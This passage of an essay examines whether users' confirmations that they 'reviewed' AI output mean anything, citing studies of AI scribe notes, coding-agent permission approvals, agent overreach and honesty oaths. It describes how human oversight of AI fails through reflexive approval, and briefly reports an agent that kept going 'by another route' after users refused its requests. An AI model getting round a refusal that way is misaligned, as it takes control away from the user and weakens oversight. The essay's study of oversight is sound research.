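Hospitals already use such confirmations for AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. UTHealth Houston's *Introducing – The AI Scribe* gives a typical wording, in which the doctor declares that she provided the services herself, has reviewed the note and has verified that it is accurate. A doctor who saw the patient but only skimmed the note could truthfully confirm the first statement and arguably the second, but not the third, and her one signature covers all three. UTHealth Houston does tell doctors to review the entire note, correct it and remove anything the software has made up. However, Nawab (2026) argues in *VERIFY*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, that no existing framework equips individual doctors to evaluate these notes before they sign.

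TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* describes a research review that distinguishes doubting an AI tool's answer, checking it, checking it successfully and acting differently as a result. Someone who checks an answer but misses the error has reviewed it in an ordinary sense, though perhaps not in the sense her employer needs.

Dissanayake and colleagues similarly distinguish between perceived oversight (whether people feel they are checking), behavioural oversight (whether they act as if they are) and effective oversight (whether the checks could reveal a problem). They gave 36 people programming tasks and an AI agent that sometimes introduced a defect without any visible sign of failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Some had made only generic checks, and others had found evidence of the defect but misread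 it. Most of these people could have agreed with "I have reviewed this code" in good faith.

The choice of definition can change the result more than any of the other explanations. Take 100 invented users, of whom 98 accept the confirmation. The two who refuse never opened the recommendation:

| What the user did | Users | False confirmations if "reviewed" means at least this |
|---|---|---|
| Never opened it | 15 | – |
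| Opened and skimmed it | 25 | 13 |
| Read all of it | 35 | 38 |
| Compared it with the records | 25 | 73 |

Depending on how a researcher defines "reviewed", the same behaviour could mean that 13% or 73% of users had made a false confirmation. Survey respondents can likewise agree truthfully that they "often" enjoy going out and that they "often" dread it. In both cases, the remedy is to replace the vague word. If the statement becomes "I have read every line and compared it with the records", and users are free to refuse, the sceptics expect many more refusals. But people who click without reading should accept it as readily as before.

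### Where the parallel with surveys breaks down

Survey respondents can agree or disagree, but many confirmations offer only a box to tick or a button to press. They are like a questionnaire with "agree" as the only option, and answers to such a questionnaire can't show whether people have a habit of agreeing.

When people can refuse to confirm, it is unclear what a refusal means. Saris and colleagues point out that a person who rejects "I am generally a happy person" may be unhappy, may feel neither happy nor unhappy, or may be happy all the time and find "generally" too weak. A doctor who refuses to confirm a note may not have read it, or may have read it closely and found a mistake. An employer who treats every refusal as a missing review would penalise some people who had reviewed carefully.

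Refusing to confirm may also stop a user from sending the invoice, prescribing the drug or closing the file, whereas a survey respondent who disagrees moves on to the next question just as if they had agreed.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for a user, also ask for approval repeatedly as they work, whereas a survey normally presents each statement once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how this makes the user an overseer as well. At two minutes per review, 100 requests a day would take more than three hours. A user who clicks 100 times a day may also stop noticing what the sentence says and click out of habit, whether or not the sentence invites agreement.

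Finally, a confirmation can assign blame. UTHealth Houston says that the provider who bills for the visit remains responsible for the note's accuracy, and it lists records showing rapid sign-off as a risk in an audit. This could make people more careful, but it could also give them a reason to claim a review that they skipped. For a user who thinks only of her own interests, skipping the review pays if:

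time saved > chance of being caught × cost of being caught

Suppose a review takes 3 minutes, and being caught would be as bad for her as losing 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes. If one false confirmation in 10,000 is discovered, her expected loss from skipping the review is 0.6 minutes, so she skips it. If one in 1,000 is discovered, the expected loss is 6 minutes, so she does the review. She confirms in both cases, because refusing would stop her work. Self-interest alone therefore predicts that nearly everyone will confirm, whether or not they have reviewed anything, so a high confirmation rate is not evidence of acquiescence.

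Some proposed tools are more like surveys. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) describes a procedure in which a professional records her own estimate, sees the AI model's answer, and then rates her agreement with it from 1 to 7. Before she signs a conclusion, which may depart from the recommendation, she also has to describe any evidence that she or the model did not consult and any point where her reasoning differs. She is free to disagree, so the findings on acquiescence apply more directly. Her rating can also be compared with her first estimate. If she first valued an asset at $100,000 and then strongly agrees with the model's $140,000, she may have acquiesced, or the model may have pointed out something she had missed. Only an independent measure of quality can show whether such a change was an improvement, as the paper acknowledges.

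### How much a click reveals

The value of a confirmation as evidence depends on how often people confirm cases they have not reviewed. Imagine 100 recommendations, of which users review 70 and confirm all 70. If they also confirm 95% of the other 30, that adds 28.5 false confirmations:

70 ÷ (70 + 28.5) = 71%

Before the click, the probability that a user had reviewed a given recommendation was 70%. After the click it is 71%, so the employer has learned almost nothing. If users confirm only 12% of the unreviewed cases, the false confirmations number 3.6:

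70 ÷ (70 + 3.6) = 95%

The 12% is close to what acquiescence alone might produce. In the earlier example, where 47% of people held a view but 52% agreed with it, about 9% of those who actually disagreed said "agree". Acquiescence at the level found in surveys would therefore leave the confirmation quite informative. The confirmation loses its value in the first case because the acceptance rate is far higher than any survey explanation predicts.

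The employer cannot tell from a single acceptance rate which case applies. The first case would produce a rate of 98.5%, but so would users who review 98.5% of recommendations and honestly decline to confirm the rest, or users who review nothing and confirm nearly everything.

A confirmation might still be useful as a reminder. If seeing the sentence leads users to review 80 of 100 recommendations instead of 70, and they still confirm 95% of the unreviewed ones, the probability that a confirmed recommendation was reviewed is 80 ÷ (80 + 19), or 81%. Of the 11 points gained over the original 70%, ten come from the additional reviews and one from the information in the click.

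### A test with an honest way out

To test whether people accept confirmations because they tend to agree, researchers could randomly assign users to three groups. The first would get the usual confirmation. The second would choose between "reviewed" and "not reviewed", with both buttons the same size and both letting the work continue. The third would see no request, which would show whether the confirmation leads people to review more.

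The two options have to be equally easy in practice as well as on the screen. If choosing "not reviewed" opens a form that asks for a reason, the honest answer becomes more work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions requiring a documented reason for agreement as well as disagreement, which would make the effort similar for both. If "not reviewed" instead passes the case to a colleague, some people will choose it to get rid of work. The test is therefore better suited to low-stakes recommendations, where an unreviewed case can safely go ahead.

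Suppose that false confirmations fall sharply among users who have the choice. The reason could be that refusing no longer stops their work, or that they no longer have a statement to agree with. Two more versions would separate these causes. One would ask "I have reviewed this recommendation: yes or no?" and the other "This recommendation still needs my review: yes or no?", which reverses the statement without a "not" that people could miss. In this invented example, the figures are the percentage of unreviewed cases that users report as reviewed:

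| Reason for false reports | Confirmation only | Choice of two buttons | "I have reviewed": yes or no | "Still needs my review": yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing stops the work | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wish to look diligent or avoid blame | 95 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Acquiescence | 95 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The confirmation alone gives the same result in every row, because refusing always stops the work. Only acquiescence makes the two yes/no wordings differ. It should also lead some people who *did* review a recommendation to say that it still needs their review, which nobody who wanted to look diligent would do. The wish to look diligent may well be strong. In the media-use study that Kalton and Schuman described, far fewer people claimed to have read the editorial page when interviewers pressed them for accuracy.

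The researchers would then compare the answers with the tool's logs. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a declaration of oversight does not prove that any took place. It recommends examining how long people spend on reviews, how often they reject or correct the AI's output, and why. It adds that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily indicate good oversight.

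Logs are better evidence that a review did not happen than that it did. A user who confirms a 600-word note two seconds after it appears has not read it, since reading it at 250 words a minute takes about 2.4 minutes. But a user who leaves the note open for three minutes may be reading it or doing something else. Dissanayake and colleagues also caution that routine clicking can look like inspection and that someone who barely touches the keyboard may be reading carefully.

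Errors in the logs would make some honest users appear to have made false reports. Suppose users review 70 of 100 recommendations, but the logs miss 7 of those reviews because the users worked unusually fast. The logs then show 37 unreviewed cases instead of 30. If users with the choice make false reports in 12% of the cases they did not review, their apparent rate would be (3.6 + 7) ÷ 37, or 29%. For users given the confirmation alone, the apparent rate would be 96% instead of 95%. The difference between the groups would shrink from 83 points to 67, but it would remain because random assignment gives both groups the same kind of log errors.

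Researchers should assign versions to users rather than to single recommendations, because someone who has seen "not reviewed" as an option may think differently about the next confirmation. To distinguish a rate of 95% from one of 80%, they would need at least 75 unreviewed cases in each group, or about 250 recommendations in each group if people skip 30% of reviews. In practice they would need more, because one user's clicks tend to resemble each other. With a larger sample, they could test saved effort and deference in the same experiment by also randomly varying the length of the recommendations and whether the request comes from a department head or a software company.

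## What people do when asked to confirm

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that isolates the effect of a sentence such as "I have reviewed this recommendation" in an AI tool. Researchers have instead studied people who accept terms of service, approve the actions of AI agents, sign medical notes or swear to tell the truth. Some of these studies show how often people accept something they have not read, and others show whether a signature or a promise changes what they do. Few can show why people accept, because refusing usually means going without something they want.

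### Terms that hardly anyone reads

For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social networking site. Most of them (74%) used a "quick join" option to skip the privacy policy. Those who opened the documents spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy and 51 seconds on the terms of service, which take about 30 and 16 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and required a first-born child as payment. Almost all the participants (98%) missed these clauses.

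Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service* describes how the two researchers later repeated the exercise with 500 people aged 50 and over. This time the terms required users to give up a kidney or another body part, and 83.4% accepted, according to YFile, York University's news site. About one in six did not accept, either because of that clause or for some other reason. Some participants said that people "should" read policies, so they knew what a careful user would do.

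A person can agree to terms she hasn't read, just as she can agree to a friend's choice of restaurant without seeing the menu. Her click is a false confirmation only if the button includes a statement that she has read them. The NameDrop studies therefore measure how often people skip the terms, but not how often they falsely claim to have read them.

The results fit the idea that people save effort, but every participant had the same long documents, so the studies cannot show whether shorter ones would have helped. Skipping the terms may also have been sensible, because someone who spends 46 minutes reading them still can't negotiate and can only make a better informed choice about whether to join. An employee who reviews an AI recommendation can usually correct it, so she has a much better reason to read it.

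In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 12 versions of a consent dialog, varying in wording and design, to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Fewer people consented when the request was polite or the buttons suggested that the decision was voluntary. The more closely the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more people accepted it.

Böhme and Köpsell think polite requests have a small positive effect, but that habit outweighed it. People had clicked through so many licence agreements that they accepted anything that looked like another one. A polite request looked unfamiliar, so they were more likely to stop and think.

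This is evidence that people don't accept such dialogs mainly out of politeness. If they did, a courteous request should have worked better. It doesn't rule out other kinds of deference, because a dialog styled like a legal document may seem more authoritative, and people who respect or fear that authority should also accept it more often. With 80,000 users, even a difference of one percentage point would be statistically significant, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their practical importance.

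People may also accept a request without taking in what they have accepted. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, found that people who saw a default button on a cookie dialog accepted cookies for more purposes than a control group did. They were also worse at recalling their choice and regretted it more often. Accepting a default is different from agreeing with a statement, but the poor recall suggests they clicked with little thought. Someone who accepts the same confirmation for the fiftieth time may give it similarly little thought.

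### Why a high approval rate proves little

Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, often ask for permission before they act. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic suspects many users approve by reflex, but it also says most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

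A careful user should approve a safe command, so the approval rate depends on the requests as well as on the user. If users never reject a request that they would find acceptable, then:

rejections = share of requests that are objectionable × share of those that users catch

Very different habits can produce the same 3% of rejections:

| Objectionable requests | Share that users catch | Rejections |
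|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 3% |
| 6% | 50% | 3% |
| 30% | 10% | 3% |

The users in the first row are perfect reviewers and those in the last row miss nine problems out of ten, but both groups approve 97% of requests.

Hospital orders are an even more extreme case. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* cites studies in which practitioners placed more than 99.9% of their orders for the correct patient. If a screen asked doctors to confirm the patient for every order, a doctor who always clicked "yes" without looking would be right more than 999 times in 1,000, and would click "yes" almost exactly as often as a colleague who checked every name.

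Claude Code's users say no more often when the agent shows them a plan for a piece of work. They reject 39% of plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. That may be true, but plans also give people more to object to. A developer may reject a safe plan because she would rather do the work in a different order. The contrast still shows that these users are willing to say no to the tool. A general tendency to agree cannot explain why they accept 97% of one kind of request and 61% of another.

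To measure how often people catch bad requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not that it was about their approvals.

The 13.6% refusal rate is the share of people who read the request multiplied by the share of those readers who refused. If every reader refused, only 13.6% read the command. If half of them refused, 27% read it. Some readers may well have approved the command because they were working in a test environment, where deleting all the files is less alarming than in their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing that an automatic check would replace most of these requests. The figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often developers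 catch dangerous commands in their own work, though even a true rate several times higher would leave many commands unread.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. We would expect this decline if people save effort, but Anthropic does not say how it decided when the dangerous command would appear. If the command appeared after a fixed amount of time, the testers who clicked fastest would have seen the most requests by then, and the decline would partly reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

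The experiment cannot test deference because every request came from the same tool. The testers also did not claim to have reviewed anything, since approving a command only gives permission to run it.

Developers may also approve requests because refusing seems pointless. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the limit they had set. The study suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, so it is not a reliable sign of growing trust. A researcher who sees approvals rise over several weeks might therefore attribute the change to respect for the agent's judgement when users have only stopped objecting.

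### Fewer requests, but more approvals

If too many requests make people careless, asking less often should make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of supervising an agent that handled everyday tasks such as email and purchases. The 113 participants, none of whom had a professional software background, all supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

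One group approved or rejected every action. An AI model reviewed the actions for a second group. The third group chose a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Participants in this group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them.

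The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but a larger share of unwanted actions went through. With four rules per person, the 140 rules came from 35 people, who together faced 245 unwanted actions. Of these, 148 (60%) went ahead, compared with about 40% in the group asked to approve every action. "Allow" rules let through only 15 of the 148, and participants approved the other 133 themselves. They therefore approved at least 58% of the unwanted actions they had to decide on.

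This result fits poorly with the simplest version of the effort-saving explanation, that people check better when they have fewer requests to check. People who had written rules may have felt that they had already done the careful part, or 18 requests in one sitting may be too few to tire anyone. Yan points out that the two designs also differed in other ways, and the true difference between them could be anywhere from 8 to 32 points. The study is weak evidence against an effect of the number of requests, but it shows that asking less often doesn't guarantee better decisions.

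An approval in Yan's study was not necessarily careless either. A participant might have read that the agent wanted to look at her bank records, decided that she didn't mind, and approved. The action was outside the assigned task, but she could truthfully have said that she had reviewed the request. Yan's figures therefore count unwanted approvals and don't measure how often people falsely confirmed that they had reviewed a request.

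### People who review and still miss the error

When people do examine an agent's work, they often miss its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how people verify an agent's steps. With a display that listed every step, participants missed small errors that had large consequences. The researchers then designed a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not noticeably more accurate.

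These participants, like the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied, could have confirmed their review in good faith, as the sceptics predict. The new display would probably have made them more willing to do so. The study provides no evidence on whether people confirm a review when they haven't looked at all.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) comes closer to testing a confirmation. Cognitive forcing functions are features that make people stop and think before they accept a tool's output. Participants used different versions of them while judging five pieces of AI-assisted writing, three of which contained planted errors. Their feedback was generally less accurate on the flawed pieces than on the two sound ones. The experiment counted missed errors separately from needless objections to sound work. An employer who tracks only the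 acceptance rate could not separate the two kinds of mistake, and could mistake a reviewer who objects at random for a careful one.

Studies of AI-drafted medical notes suggest that people can take a sign-off seriously. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, doctors and other providers rated 494 notes drafted by an AI scribe. They reported that 104 (21.1%) needed no editing and that most of the others needed changes to less than a quarter of the text. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes corrections to names, medication doses and test details. Clinicians are also selective with AI-drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real-world trials seldom used these drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use.

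A doctor who corrects a dose in a note has read at least that line, so an edit is better evidence of review than a signature, although it doesn't show that the doctor read the rest. The absence of edits is harder to interpret, because a note that needs no changes looks the same in the record whether the doctor read it closely or not at all. A doctor who only skimmed the note will also report that it needed no changes.

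This kind of review can be worthwhile. *For the record*, an overview of voice technology in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to find than mistakes, because the reader has to notice what is not on the page. In simulations, clinicians averaged 4.5 minutes editing each draft, so a doctor who saw 20 patients in a day would need an hour and a half. If people save effort, notes from the end of a busy clinic should contain fewer edits and more errors than those from the start. None of these studies tested that, and none gave doctors an equally easy way to say that they had not reviewed a note.

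### Signing does not guarantee honesty

A confirmation might be useful even if an employer learns nothing from it, as long as it makes people behave better. A well-known 2012 paper seemed to show through experiments that people reported more honestly if they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. Governments tried the idea on their own forms.

*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new studies with 5,794 people, conducted by all five researchers from the original paper and two others. One study repeated the original's first laboratory experiment. Participants solved puzzles against the clock, then reported their earnings and travel expenses on a mock tax form. The experimenters paid them according to what they reported, but could check how many puzzles each person had solved.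 The form's declaration included the words "I carefully examined this return", which makes it similar to the confirmation statement.

The position of the signature made no detectable difference in any of the six studies. The original experiment found an effect of about one standard deviation with 101 people in three groups. The replication had 1,235 people in two groups, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect a tenth as large.

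The new paper also raised doubts about the original field study, in which 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their mileage. Before the study began, customers in the group that signed at the top had driven about 15,000 miles less, on average, than those in the other group. Random assignment would almost never produce such a large gap with so many people. The journal retracted the 2012 paper on 13 September 2021, according to Mazar (2023), who co-wrote it.

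In the repeated experiment, 56% of those who signed at the end, which is the usual practice, overstated their results and then declared that, as far as they knew, the form was correct. Some may have miscounted, but the experimenters paid up to $42 for the reported results and expenses, and money explains the false declarations better than a tendency to agree. In another of the six studies, the rate was 23%. The two studies differed in task, payment and participants, so comparing them doesn't show which of these mattered.

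Kristal and colleagues stress that they compared two positions for a signature and did not compare signing with not signing. They therefore leave open whether a confirmation statement is better than none. They also cannot say much about deference, because they did not vary who asked for the signature.

### Promises made in advance

Studies of honesty oaths compare people who make a declaration with people who don't. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants took an oath or saw none, then played an online game in which they could earn more by evading tax. Ten oaths significantly improved tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. If no oath had worked, only about one of the 21 would be expected to show a significant effect by chance.

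The other 11 oaths did not produce a significant improvement, so the wording matters. Zickfeld and colleagues asked experts and laypeople to predict which oaths would be most effective. According to the published summary, both groups failed, although the experts came closer. An employer who writes a confirmation statement by intuition therefore has no particular reason to expect it to work well.

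These results are compatible with the failure to find any effect of signing first. Signing the tax form might have helped a little whether the signature was at the top or the bottom, or it might have made no difference, like many other declarations.

Smaller studies also suggest modest effects. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports that oaths reduced the odds of dishonesty by about a fifth. If half of all people would cheat without an oath, about 44% would cheat with one. In one of its studies, though, the oath made people less honest, possibly because they resented the pressure. Making a commitment to another person had no effect. This is mild evidence against deference, since people who want to please someone should find a commitment to that person harder to break. The result might differ if the other person were their manager.

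In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, people offered an oath to sign sent dishonest messages 41% of the time, compared with 56% for people not offered one. The difference could be due to chance (one-sided test, p = .07). The oath had a clearer effect on selfish lies, which benefit the liar at someone else's expense, than on lies that benefit both sides. An oath might therefore do less to prevent a false confirmation that seems harmless, such as one about a routine invoice, than one about a patient's treatment, which would count as a selfish lie.

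An oath of this kind is a promise about the future, while "I have reviewed this recommendation" is a report about the past. By the time the user sees that statement, she has already done the review or skipped it, so honesty can only affect whether she admits skipping it. A promise such as "I will check this recommendation against the records" could still affect whether she does the review. If it raised the share of recommendations that people review by as much as the successful oaths raised tax compliance, a share of 70% would become roughly 75% to 79%. The effect could be smaller, though, because a review takes time, while declaring income honestly in a game takes no more work than lying. People might also take the promise less seriously if they made it 100 times a day than if they made it once.

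*Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* measures skipped work and false reports separately. Online workers were asked to flip a coin ten times and report the number of heads. An honest person gets ten heads only once in 1,024 attempts on average, so a large number of such reports reveals lying. The time each worker took indicates who probably skipped the flips. Younger workers and men were more likely both to exaggerate and to skip the flips. Explanations based on personal disposition predict such differences between people, but a single session cannot show whether they last.

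### Checks that need no confirmation

A tool can also help people check their work without asking them to confirm anything. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers 2,558,746 orders for 71,851 patients. Doctors placed significantly fewer orders for the wrong person when the screen displayed the patient's photograph. The photograph required no clicks or extra time, so there was no prompt for doctors to accept by reflex.

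We would expect this if people skip checks to save effort, because glancing at a face is easier than comparing names and numbers. However, the researchers did not randomly decide which patients had a photograph on file. Patients with one might, for example, have visited more often and been more familiar to the staff.

Hospitals can detect many wrong-patient orders automatically by searching for orders that a doctor cancels and then places again for someone else. This "retract-and-reorder" method misses mistakes that no one notices, but it measures what happened to the order rather than what the doctor said about it. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reviewed 15 papers on such searches. Researchers could evaluate a confirmation statement the same way, by comparing the errors that get through with and without it.

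### Responsibility without information

Confirmations can be defended as a way to establish who is responsible for a mistake, even if a click proves nothing else. A tenant who signs a lease without reading it still owes the rent, and a doctor who signs a note without reading it is still responsible for what it says. The person who signed also can no longer say that nobody told her to check.

Official guidance on AI scribes relies heavily on clinicians to check the text. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 documents from regulators, governments and health organisations. The documents repeatedly treated text from an AI scribe as provisional until a clinician had reviewed and authenticated it, which Atiku calls a "drafting fiction". Those that dealt directly with scribes made the clinician's check the central safeguard.

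Responsibility may also affect how people work. In interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, doctors said that they edited notes partly to meet legal and evidentiary standards. This supports the prediction that fear of consequences can increase review, but it doesn't show that the confirmation sentence causes the increase. Doctors have professional duties for their notes regardless of the button's wording, and the system already records who accepted each note.

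The defence also assumes that the person who signs has real control over the result. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) objects that a human operator may remain responsible for a decision while the AI system partly shapes her judgement by changing what she pays attention to and how confident she feels.

Atiku found that the guidance does not specify what support clinicians need to catch invented details, omissions and their own excessive trust in the software. Atiku recommends that future guidance define a reasonable check and set aside time for it. If a hospital books 20 patients a day and leaves no time for the hour and a half of editing, the doctor's signature makes her responsible for a review she had no time to do.
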